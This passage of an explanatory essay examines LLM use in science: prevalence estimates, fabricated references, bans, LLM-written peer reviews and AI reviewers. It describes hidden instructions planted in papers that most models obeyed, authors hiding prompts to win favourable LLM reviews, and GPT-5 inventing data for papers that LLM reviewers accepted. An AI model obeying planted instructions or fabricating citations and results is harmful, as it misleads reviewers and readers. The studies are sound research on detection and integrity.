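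The method can also find LLM use where there was none. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, ran Liang's estimator on computer-science papers from 2020 to 2022 and got an LLM share of 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers. They used these figures as false positive rates to correct the later estimates. The corrected shares for 2025 were 28.2% for review papers and 18.9% for other papers.

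Detectors give lower figures for biomedicine than vocabulary counts do because they count only papers with passages they flag as AI-written. Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram found such a passage in 12.4% of 2025 papers. A paper in which an LLM only rephrased some sentences can add to the vocabulary count without containing any passage that Pangram would flag.

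### Could people have picked up the words themselves?

All the vocabulary methods depend on an estimate of how people would write today if LLMs did not exist. A 2026 study of astronomy found LLM help in over half of recent papers, but acknowledges that "every estimate in this literature rests on the model chosen for it". The blogger telescoper quotes this passage in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (2026) and recommends the study.

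If people have started to copy LLMs' vocabulary, the linear trend from 2018 to 2022 may be a poor baseline for 2025, which would make the estimate too high. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that words associated with LLMs also became more common in unscripted speech on podcasts. But other people avoid notorious words such as "delve", which would make the estimate too low. Holzwarth and colleagues say they don't know which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing.

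Because so few papers lack a marker word, even a modest change in human habits would noticeably change the estimate. In the comparison of countries, 95% of papers in 2025 contained a marker word, and the estimate of 68% implies that about 84% would have without LLMs. If imitation had raised that figure to 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%. A simulation by Holzwarth and colleagues recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points, but it used known human word frequencies, so it tested the arithmetic but not the extrapolation of those frequencies. Surveys offer some independent support. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing, close to the 77% estimated for that year's papers.

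Topaz and Bahl raise a more basic objection. They argue that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many papers involved LLMs. Lee (2026) largely accepts this in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, a study of 398,296 abstracts. For 2026, the most affected single word gave a lower bound of 16.1%, and a set of rarer words gave a lower bound of 33.0%. A rebuilt version of Holzwarth's estimator gave 72.1%. These figures are compatible because the first two are only lower bounds, but they show how much of a high estimate comes from assuming that nearly every assisted text contains a marker word.

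Lee also tested the method on years before ChatGPT, when the correct estimate was zero, and neither lower bound ever exceeded 2.9 percentage points. The change in vocabulary is therefore very unlikely to be an artifact of the trend line. The prevalence it implies depends on how authors use LLMs. Lee estimated a prevalence of between 77% and 97% after calibrating with abstracts that models wrote from scratch. Models that only polished existing abstracts changed the vocabulary so little that no amount of polishing could have produced the observed shift.

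The marker words are also changing. In the English abstracts of the same articles, a list of 33 well-known markers appeared in 10% of abstracts before 2023, 41% in 2025 and 32% in 2026, while newer markers such as "foundational" continued to spread. A count based on the old list could therefore show LLM use falling while it was still rising.

The evidence supports the claim that LLMs were used in most biomedical papers by the end of 2025. The 89% figure is much less certain, and it would be unwise to base a rule on the share being 89% rather than, say, 70%.

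### When nearly everyone uses an LLM

LLM use is poor evidence of fraud if most papers show it. Suppose that 2% of papers are fraudulent and that an LLM helped with every one of them. If LLMs also helped with 89% of all papers, learning that a paper had such help would raise the chance of fraud from 2% to about 2.2%. At the UK's rate of 28%, the chance would rise to about 7%. Both figures would be lower if some fraudulent papers were written without an LLM.

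In *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), Andrew Gray of University College London says journals struggle to identify bad papers from traces of LLM use because text polished by an LLM carries the same traces as text generated by one. Telescoper, who edits an astrophysics journal, blames much of the rise in submissions on people who use LLMs to quickly produce plausible but flawed articles. He is not worried about competent scientists who use them to work faster.

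Lee's paper illustrates why LLM use is a poor guide to whether a paper's results can be checked. Lee declares that Anthropic's Claude wrote all of its English and code, following instructions typed in Korean. A rule against machine-written prose would exclude the paper, but its frequency tables and code are public, so readers can rerun the counts, which is more than most human-written papers allow.

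### References to papers that do not exist

Fabricated references cite sources that don't exist, which readers can discover by looking them up. They are evidence about whether someone checked the text, regardless of who or what wrote it. LLMs often produce them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten models and found that every fabricated one came in response to a prompt that asked for citations. In 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for citations, the models gave no formal ones.

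Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched for fabricated references in 2,471,758 papers from PubMed Central, and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes their method. Many references carry an identifier that points to a database record. The team's software retrieved that record and compared it with the reference as the paper gave it. If the two didn't match, further filters removed likely false alarms, such as formatting differences. The software then looked for the claimed publication in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classed the reference as fabricated if none of the four had the publication, and otherwise as an ordinary error with the wrong identifier.

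Of 97.1 million references checked, 4,046 were fabricated, in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. The twelvefold increase given in some reports refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, all of them fitted to the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists.

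Topaz's team estimated that 91% of the references their system flagged as fabricated were fabricated, so a few hundred of the 4,046 may be genuine. They did not estimate how many fabricated references the system missed. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, and this probably excluded a great many fabricated ones. A publication that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference is counted only if it carries another paper's identifier.

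A second audit suggests how large the gap could be. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, PubMed Central and SSRN, a server for social-science preprints. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or incomplete databases, so the team counted only the increase in unmatched references over the rate before LLMs, much as Holzwarth and colleagues count only the excess use of a word. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. For PubMed Central, they estimate 8,140 in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in three years.

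Zhao's figures are estimates for the whole corpus, so they don't identify which unmatched references are fabricated. They also depend on the assumption that nothing else raised the number of failed matches after 2022. But fields with more LLM-style writing also had more unmatched references, as one would expect if LLMs were the main cause. Topaz's team could not determine the cause in individual papers, and listed paper mills and deliberate misconduct as possible causes alongside careless LLM use. The team found two authors at the core of 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects such as gene editing and gut bacteria.

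### Bans and late rejections

Editors and reviewers miss most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes 100 fabricated references that GPTZero's staff confirmed in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, each reviewed by three to five people. At the time of Topaz's audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works.

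In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer-science section, gave fabricated references as one example. His other examples, 404 Media reported, were model comments left in the text, such as an offer to make further changes or a note to replace illustrative data with real numbers. After the ban, arXiv will accept an author's work only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it first. The librarian Aaron Tay points out that Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page.

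Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and only some must then submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers. All co-authors who agreed to be listed share responsibility. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave it to the group to find and discipline the member who posted the paper.

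During final checks in 2026, the chairs of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) annual conference found fabricated references in over 100 accepted papers and desk-rejected them all. Software flagged possible problems, and senior members of the programme committee then confirmed by hand that the references did not exist. ACL rejects papers with fabricated references whether a person or an LLM made them up, so the chairs did not have to establish which had done so. The affected authors had to go through the normal resubmission process. ICLR also desk-rejects such papers and treats fabricated references as a breach of its code of ethics.

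These penalties are based on the assumption that one fabricated reference discredits the whole paper. Dietterich argued that "we can't trust anything in the paper" if its authors didn't check the LLM's output. In *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a statistics blogger discusses the NeurIPS cases and asks what anyone can conclude about the rest of such a paper, and whether authors should be allowed to correct it. Such a paper may have good data and an unchecked literature review, like the epidemiologist's.

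Zhao's audit offers some support for Dietterich. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected contained fabricated references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, even though the moderators do not systematically check reference lists. Fabricated references therefore tend to occur in papers that have other problems, which justifies a closer look at the data and methods. They don't show that the results are wrong, so rejecting a paper because of them is easier to defend as a penalty for failing to check the references than as a finding about the science.

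Enforcement may be the harder problem. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills, welcomes arXiv's ban as a measure against the mills. Reese Richardson, another integrity researcher, notes that thousands of manuscripts a year could fall under the ban, and that staff would have to judge each case and hear appeals. If arXiv acts on only a few, he says, authors will have little reason to change their habits.

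### Honest errors and clean reference lists

Even after the steep rise, Topaz's method catches about one paper in 277, although LLMs probably helped with most of the others. Better searching would find more, since the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points in Zhao's four collections. But most LLM-assisted papers would still have no fabricated references to find, and some of their authors will have checked the references and nothing else.

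Ordinary citation errors make fabricated references harder to identify. Reviews cited by Topaz's team found some error in about one in four references in medical journals, and a wrong year or a misspelt author is no sign of fabrication. Real publications can also be missing from the databases, especially if they are old or not in English. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five free checking tools on 104 references from three documents, 33 of which were fabricated or had other serious faults. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the faulty ones. The test is small, but an editor who acted on such output without checking it would punish many honest authors.

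Checking suspicious references can greatly reduce the number that appear to be fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspicious references in computing education and confirmed 30 by hand, in 14 papers. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported problems with 17% of the references in 50 surveys of AI research. When the team checked the source files, they found that about 0.14% of the references were fabricated. The rest of the 17% came from the way their software had extracted and classified the citations.

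This evidence may also be temporary, because an LLM with access to web or database search can look up a paper before citing it, and authors can run a checking tool before they submit. So far, search has not ended the problem. Zhao and colleagues found the steepest rise from mid-2024, and suggest that AI search tools and research assistants may have contributed by making it easier to add citations automatically. In Topaz's audit, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers was still rising in early 2026, though only from 51.3 to 56.9, and papers published then had been prepared with tools that were already months old.

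Sigurðsson says that arXiv has less trouble finding tools than testing and installing them, because they soon go out of date as AI changes and authors adapt. Paper mills have more reason to adapt than careless researchers do. A mill can easily escape a check for fabricated references by looking up every reference before submitting.

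## When models write the reviews of papers that models wrote

Journals rely on reviewers to judge whether a manuscript's argument and results are sound, because even looking up every reference can't establish that. Many reviewers now use LLMs too, so a journal could publish a model-written paper based on model-written reviews, without any person having thought hard about it.

### How many reviews LLMs write

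Pangram's developers estimated that LLMs generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, though Saha and colleagues doubt the figure because detectors also flag some reviews that an LLM only polished. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) found that such estimates depend heavily on the detector. He set two research detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, to flag 0.1% of reviews from before 2023. At that setting, MELD flagged 44.6% of the ICLR 2026 reviews and GigaCheck flagged 16.5%. For ICLR 2027, whose reviews became public in November 2026, MELD's share rose to 62.7% and GigaCheck's to 16.8%.

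Across 415,248 reviews from 2023 onwards, the two detectors gave the same verdict 73% of the time. Detectors with these flag rates would agree on 59% of reviews by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

(0.73 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.34

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.34 is poor.

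The detectors disagree partly because they treat polished text differently. MELD flagged all of 5,000 reviews that LLMs had written from papers, but also 39.5% of human reviews that an LLM had polished. GigaCheck flagged 65.6% of the generated reviews and 7.7% of the polished ones. If these rates applied to ICLR 2026, a mix of about 17% generated and 70% polished reviews would produce both detectors' results. For ICLR 2027, the same calculation gives a polished share above 100%, so the rates don't hold for those reviews, and they may not have held in 2026 either.

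Journals have the same problem, probably to a smaller extent. In Gusev's sample from 2024 to 2026, MELD flagged 31.4% of reviews at the PLOS journals and 21.3% at the geoscience publisher Copernicus, while GigaCheck flagged 22.9% at PLOS and 6.9% at Copernicus. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12% for *Nature Communications* in 2025.

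Another way to find out whether reviewers use LLMs is to ask them. ICML had two policies for reviewers in 2026. The conservative policy banned LLMs, except those built into tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their text, but not to look for strengths and weaknesses, suggest points or draft the review. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers anonymously after the conference. Of the 732 respondents who had worked under the ban, 22.5% admitted using an LLM.

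The survey was voluntary and left out the reviewers whom ICML had already caught, so the true share is probably higher. In a sample of reviews of papers under the ban, Pangram labelled only 52% as human-written. It flagged none of the untouched human reviews in Saha and colleagues' test, so most of the other 48% probably had some LLM help, if only with the wording. LLMs have probably helped write or edit about half or more of recent reviews at the largest machine-learning conferences, though the share they wrote outright is much less certain.

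### ICML's hidden-phrase test

ICML enforced its ban with instructions hidden in the papers' PDFs rather than with a style detector. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and added an instruction, invisible to a human reader, that told any LLM to use both phrases in its review. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had only been pointing out the hidden instruction (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

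A reviewer could in principle use both phrases by accident. Suppose a review happens to contain *k* of the dictionary's *N* phrases. The probability that the organisers drew two of those is

*k*(*k* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

With *N* = 170,000 and *k* = 8, this is about 1 in 500 million. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained eight such phrases, the chance of at least one false match among them, called the family-wise error rate, would be about 0.0001. Agarwal and colleagues give the same figure for their test. A style detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 53 of the same reviews.

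The hidden-phrase test comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. A style detector may flag the same innocent reviewer every year because she happens to write like an LLM, and its error rate can change as people pick up phrases from machine text. In the hidden-phrase test, the organisers draw the phrase at random, so the error rate doesn't depend on assumptions about how people write. They need a large set of phrases to draw from to keep accidental matches rare. One of the schemes that Rao and colleagues tried used 1,200 possible opening phrases, which could have produced up to 44 accidental matches in 53,000 reviews.

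An accused reviewer also faces more than a score. She faces the specific claim that she put this file into an LLM and used the output. The test suits a complete ban particularly well. Any use of an LLM broke the rule under ICML's conservative policy, so the organisers didn't have to decide whether an LLM had polished a review or generated it.

They found 795 reviews with both phrases, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to work without LLMs. For 51 of these reviewers, more than half of their reviews contained both phrases. ICML deleted the 795 reviews. It also rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the reviewers, who had been required to review in order to submit their own work. The rejections also affected co-authors, some of whom may have known nothing about the reviews.

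The test misses many violations. A reviewer can reword the output or remove the instruction, and the LLM may ignore it, though in trials shortly before the submission deadline most models followed it more than 80% of the time. The test was also publicly known for almost the entire review period. The 506 reviewers it caught made up nearly 5% of those under the ban. Of the remaining reviewers under the ban who answered a survey, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. If those respondents were typical, the test caught about one violator in six. Some of the reviewers it missed may only have had an LLM polish their own text without uploading the paper, which the test cannot detect.

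Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of respondents said they had used an LLM, but only 2.9% of about 34,000 reviews contained both phrases, which suggests the same weakness. The test seems to catch reviewers who paste in a model's output almost unchanged. A match is therefore strong evidence of a violation, but an editor can conclude very little from the absence of one.

NeurIPS hid similar instructions in its papers later in 2026, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, who says such a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, which made the instructions visible. He first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, and changed his mind only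 when he found instructions in a second paper. An author could lose a good review this way because of text the organisers added. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey thinks such tests blame reviewers too much for peer review's problems.

Atito also found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. One of the phrases reported from NeurIPS was "The claims of the paper", which anyone might write. If NeurIPS used ordinary phrases like this in every paper, ICML's error rate would not apply to the NeurIPS test. The organisers declined to discuss details. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML test, told The Transmitter that he had hardly ever seen such strong support for a change to peer review.

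### The closed-loop argument

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) warn of publication loops in which LLMs both write and assess research, with no person in between. Their premise is that reviewers use LLMs to judge papers as well as to word their reviews. LLMs share blind spots, so three LLM reviews may catch little more than one. They also rate papers more highly when the prose is fluent or resembles their own. A well-written but unsound paper will therefore pass.

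Văduva and colleagues add that good papers could suffer too. They argue that machine reviewers will favour work that fits familiar patterns, and that researchers will learn to tailor their writing to those reviewers.

A model's blind spots matter if reviewers rely on its judgement, but not if they use it only to correct their English. In the ICML survey, the most common uses were polishing (73.8% of reviewers who used an LLM) and understanding the paper (66.5%). But 36.5% of respondents under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. Under that policy, 24.2% had used an LLM to think of feedback or questions, 16.2% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% to identify strengths or weaknesses. The rules didn't mention checking technical correctness, which 40.7% had used an LLM to do. Several reviewers blamed their workload, and one admitted that the LLM may have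 changed their final judgement.

Area chairs, who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, can also delegate work to LLMs. Of 160 who responded to a survey, 46.9% had used an LLM. Nearly half of those who described their use had it combine the reviewers' views.

ICML assigned some papers and reviewers to the policies at random, which let Kim, Deng and colleagues test whether the policies changed any outcomes. The organisers moved 1,686 papers whose authors had accepted the permissive policy to the conservative one. They accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of those left under the permissive policy, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

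The trial could have missed a real effect of LLM use on scores, because the policies changed reviewers' behaviour only modestly. Pangram labelled 48.2% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, and 35.4% among those assigned to the permissive policy. Where both groups reviewed the same paper, the difference in scores was close to zero, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 points either way. If the whole effect came from the roughly 13% of reviews that changed category, using an LLM could shift a reviewer's score by about half a point without the trial detecting it. An earlier study of ICLR 2024, summarised by Văduva and colleagues, found that AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores and raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 4.9 percentage points. That study had no random assignment, so reviewers who used LLMs may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

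### Reviews that repeat each other

A journal asks several people to review a paper partly because they notice different things. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of spotting a flaw. If they read independently, all three will miss it 6.4% of the time. If they all rely on the same model, and it gives each of them the same result, all three will miss it 40% of the time.

Gusev measured how similar reviews have become by having an LLM list the problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, this overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. In 2027, a third review raised on average 5.46 problems that the first two had not, down from 6.12 a year earlier, so an extra reviewer still contributes a lot.

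Pairs of reviews that MELD flagged overlapped more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper, by 4.5 percentage points at ICLR in 2026 and 2027 and by 5.4 points at the journals. Shared phrasing can't explain most of this difference, because when Gusev had an LLM polish older human reviews without changing their points, the overlap rose by only 0.5 points. He also flagged the most machine-like reviews from before ChatGPT, and these did not overlap noticeably more than others.

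LLM use may not account for the whole rise at ICLR, because overlap between unflagged reviews also went up, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used LLMs without being detected. ICLR's 2027 form also began asking for "critical" strengths and weaknesses, which could have steered reviewers towards the same major problems. An earlier change to the form, in 2023, had raised overlap by about a percentage point. LLM agents wrote all the code and text of *Twice-Told Critiques* under Gusev's supervision, and he has released the reviews, the lists of problems and the code for others to check.

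A study with human judges found a larger difference. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and others from three AI agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers, and estimate that both made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3% of pairs from two people.

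Replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer, however, only slightly reduces the diversity of criticism. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and another human raised 25.8%. Replacing the whole panel would reduce diversity much more. The three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the things the human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms. The danger is therefore greatest when every reviewer of a paper independently uses an LLM, since none of them knows that the others have done so.

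### Do LLM reviewers prefer LLM prose?

There is less evidence on whether LLM reviewers reward writing like their own. In Zheng's comparison of ICLR reviews, machine reviewers still slightly rewarded elaborate vocabulary after human reviewers had stopped doing so. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. According to that paper's title, LLM evaluators recognise and favour their own output, but judging a passage of text is a different task from reviewing a manuscript.

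A clean test would have a person and a model each write up the same study, then compare the scores an LLM gives the two versions. Jiang and colleagues ran a related but less direct experiment. One of their methods for making invented papers persuasive was to polish the presentation, with consistent terms, tidy captions and flawless cross-references. LLM reviewers accepted 44% of these papers at the stricter of two cut-offs. The experiment had no unpolished versions for comparison, so we don't know how much the polish contributed. Another of their methods, boasting of extraordinary results, worked better.

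### Fabricated papers and planted instructions

Unsound papers can pass LLM reviewers even if those reviewers aren't biased towards LLM prose. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 write complete machine-learning papers without running any experiments. It invented the data and drew figures from them. Three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed each paper. To set cut-offs for acceptance, the team had the same models score 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. One cut-off matched the conference's acceptance rate of 32%. The other was lower, and papers scoring above it had at least an even chance of acceptance by people.

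| How GPT-5 made the paper persuasive | Accepted at the stricter cut-off | Accepted at the lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| Added polished but invented statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| Polished the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Hid a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% |
| Chose only favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% |
| Combined all five | 52.0% | 69.0% |

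Even the least successful method did as well as real submissions, and the most successful did about twice as well. The reviewers sometimes flagged possible fabrication but still recommended acceptance. When o3 raised an integrity concern, it still gave the paper an accepting score 26% to 52% of the time, depending on the method.

Asking the models to look for fabrication did not help much. On a mix of 50 real and 50 invented papers, the share with at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. The best of the three models flagged 82% of the invented papers and 45% of the real ones. An editor could at least require a person to resolve every warning before accepting a paper, as Jiang and colleagues recommend.

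No human reviewers took part, so these results don't show that people would have done better. The models are from 2025 and read each paper once, without tools. Kim, Deng and colleagues mention an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the organisers had inserted. If invented numbers are plausible and consistent with one another, a careful expert reading only the manuscript may be no more likely than a model to notice them.

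Some authors have also used a cruder method, hiding instructions in their manuscripts that ask LLMs for a favourable review. ICML's test suggests this could work, because most leading models obeyed the organisers' hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. The organisers asked models only to add two harmless phrases, which is a smaller request than changing a verdict, so authors may well succeed less often. Jiang and colleagues left such instructions out of their experiment, and including them might have raised the acceptance rates. A journal can search files for hidden text before sending them to reviewers, but a reviewer who finds some may not know whether the authors or the organisers put it there.

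### Errors that people miss

The case for AI review is strongest where models add to human judgement, whereas the closed-loop argument concerns models that replace it, often in secret. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were unlike any that people had raised. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, though they rated them as highly significant somewhat less often than the criticisms that people had also made.

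Kim, Yoon and colleagues also compared the AI reviewers with the best and worst human reviewer of each paper, as the scientists had ranked them. The best human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92% of the time, compared with 79% for the worst and between 82% and 86% for the three AI reviewers. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often important. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60% were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer.

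The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. This limit may have raised the average quality of the AI reviewers' criticisms by leaving out their weaker points. All 82 papers were later published in selective journals, so the study shows little about how these reviewers would handle a bad paper. Common AI mistakes included not knowing a subfield's conventions and losing track of material across long papers and supplements.

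Zubeldia and colleagues tested for errors more directly. They inserted a total of 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors ranged from a slightly misquoted value to percentages that add up to more than 100, and were of four types: mathematics, numerical results, citations and general inconsistencies. Twelve AI reviewers read the papers. The table gives the share of errors that some of these reviewers found.

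| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical (several models, with tools) | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 61% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 12% | 11% |
| OpenReviewer-8B (small open model) | 1% | 2% |

Three leading models given the same one-sentence prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in how often they found errors. So an author who learns only that an "AI reviewer" checked her paper knows very little about how thorough the check was. The differences are also some evidence that models don't all miss the same errors, although models that find different numbers of errors may still miss the same hard ones.

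The team also gave the reviewers unaltered copies of the papers and measured what share of their objections were clearly false. The share was below 10% for most systems, and for Skepthical it was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems. An editor should probably have someone check a mathematical objection before sending it to the author.

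Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, one of the reviewers they tested. LLMs judged most of the results, and humans checked those for only one paper. Citation errors in astrophysics were hard for every system to find. Skepthical found 47% of them because it had to open the cited papers, while no other reviewer found more than 27%. Claude Code, a coding agent, could have fetched the papers but never did.

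AAAI, another large conference on artificial intelligence, tried official AI reviews on its whole main track in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system checked each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no scores or recommendations. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

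The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught.

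Only 14% said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. This suggests that most reviewers didn't just adopt the AI review's conclusions, but it also limits how much the reviews can have helped. The survey was voluntary and was run by the people who built the system. In a separate test with 783 planted flaws, the system found 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Its lowest rate was 45%, for flaws in a paper's claims to significance. The most frequent complaint in written comments was poor judgement of novelty and importance. This gives some support to the worry of Văduva and colleagues that machine reviewers will undervalue unusual work, and is a good reason to leave the decision to people.

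An LLM can also help by commenting on a reviewer's draft instead of reviewing the paper, so the reviewer still has to form an opinion first. Kim, Deng and colleagues describe a randomised study of this kind of feedback, covering more than 20,000 reviews for ICLR 2025. Of the reviewers who received it, 27% revised their reviews, and blinded judges found the revised versions more informative.

Good results on planted errors don't carry over to fabricated papers. A planted error usually contradicts something else in the paper or in the sources it cites, so a careful reader can find it without knowing what happened in the laboratory. A competent forger makes the text, tables and figures agree, so a reviewer needs something other than the manuscript to find the fraud. The AI reviewers of *Nature*-family papers could open the authors' code where it was available, and one of them ran a program and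 showed that its central calculation failed on certain inputs. AI agents that rerun a whole analysis can check more, if the authors share their code and data.

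## Rerunning shared code and data

When authors share their code and data, others can rerun the analysis and see whether it produces the paper's numbers. A forger would then need a dataset that produces those numbers, as well as text, tables and figures that agree with one another. But an editor's report that someone "checked the code and data" could mean anything from opening a link to repeating the whole study, and the lighter checks leave much unverified.

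### Five degrees of checking

The team in the earlier example reported a five-point drop in blood pressure among 200 patients. A checker could establish any of the following about their paper.

| What the checker finds | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| **The files exist.** The link opens, and there is a spreadsheet and a script. | The spreadsheet may be incomplete, or the script may belong to an earlier draft. |
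| **The code runs.** The script finishes without an error. | It may print a drop of three points. |
| **The output matches the paper.** The script prints five. | The analysis may be unsuitable, or someone may have mistyped or invented the readings. |
| **The result survives other analyses.** Other reasonable choices also give about five. | The 200 patients may be unusual by chance, and every analysis shares the same faulty readings. |
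| **New data agree.** Another team finds a similar drop in new patients. | Both studies may share a flaw in their design, and the first team may not have done the work it described. |

The checks get more demanding down the table, but a paper can fail an easier check and still pass a harder one. For example, a drug's effect may show up in new patients even though the original script no longer runs. Replication is the best evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure, but it can't show that the original team treated anyone, because others can replicate a result based on invented readings if the drug really works.

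Code that runs on its author's computer can fail on another. Vilhuber (2024), in *Reproducibility in an AI World*, lists the usual reasons. The second computer may lack the right software packages or folders, or the script may depend on files left over from the author's earlier runs. A main script that runs all the others in the correct order prevents some of these problems. Only 31% of 8,280 code and data packages from about 20 leading economics journals included such a script.

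Vilhuber also tried a short script from 2023 that sends a question to an OpenAI model. The script stopped and waited for someone to type in an access key. It then failed because OpenAI's software library had dropped a command it used, and failed again because his account had no credit. After he fixed these problems, the script printed a list of 20 possible harms from AI, but the list differed from the one in 2023. If a paper relies on an online model, rerunning its code may therefore never give matching output, even if its authors are honest, unless they keep the model's original responses.

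Rerunning shared code and getting the same output doesn't show that a result is robust. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports independent reanalyses of the data behind one claim from each of 100 studies, with at least five analysts per claim. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.2. The analysts reached the original conclusion 74% of the time. In 24% of cases they found no effect or an inconclusive one, and in 2% they found the opposite.

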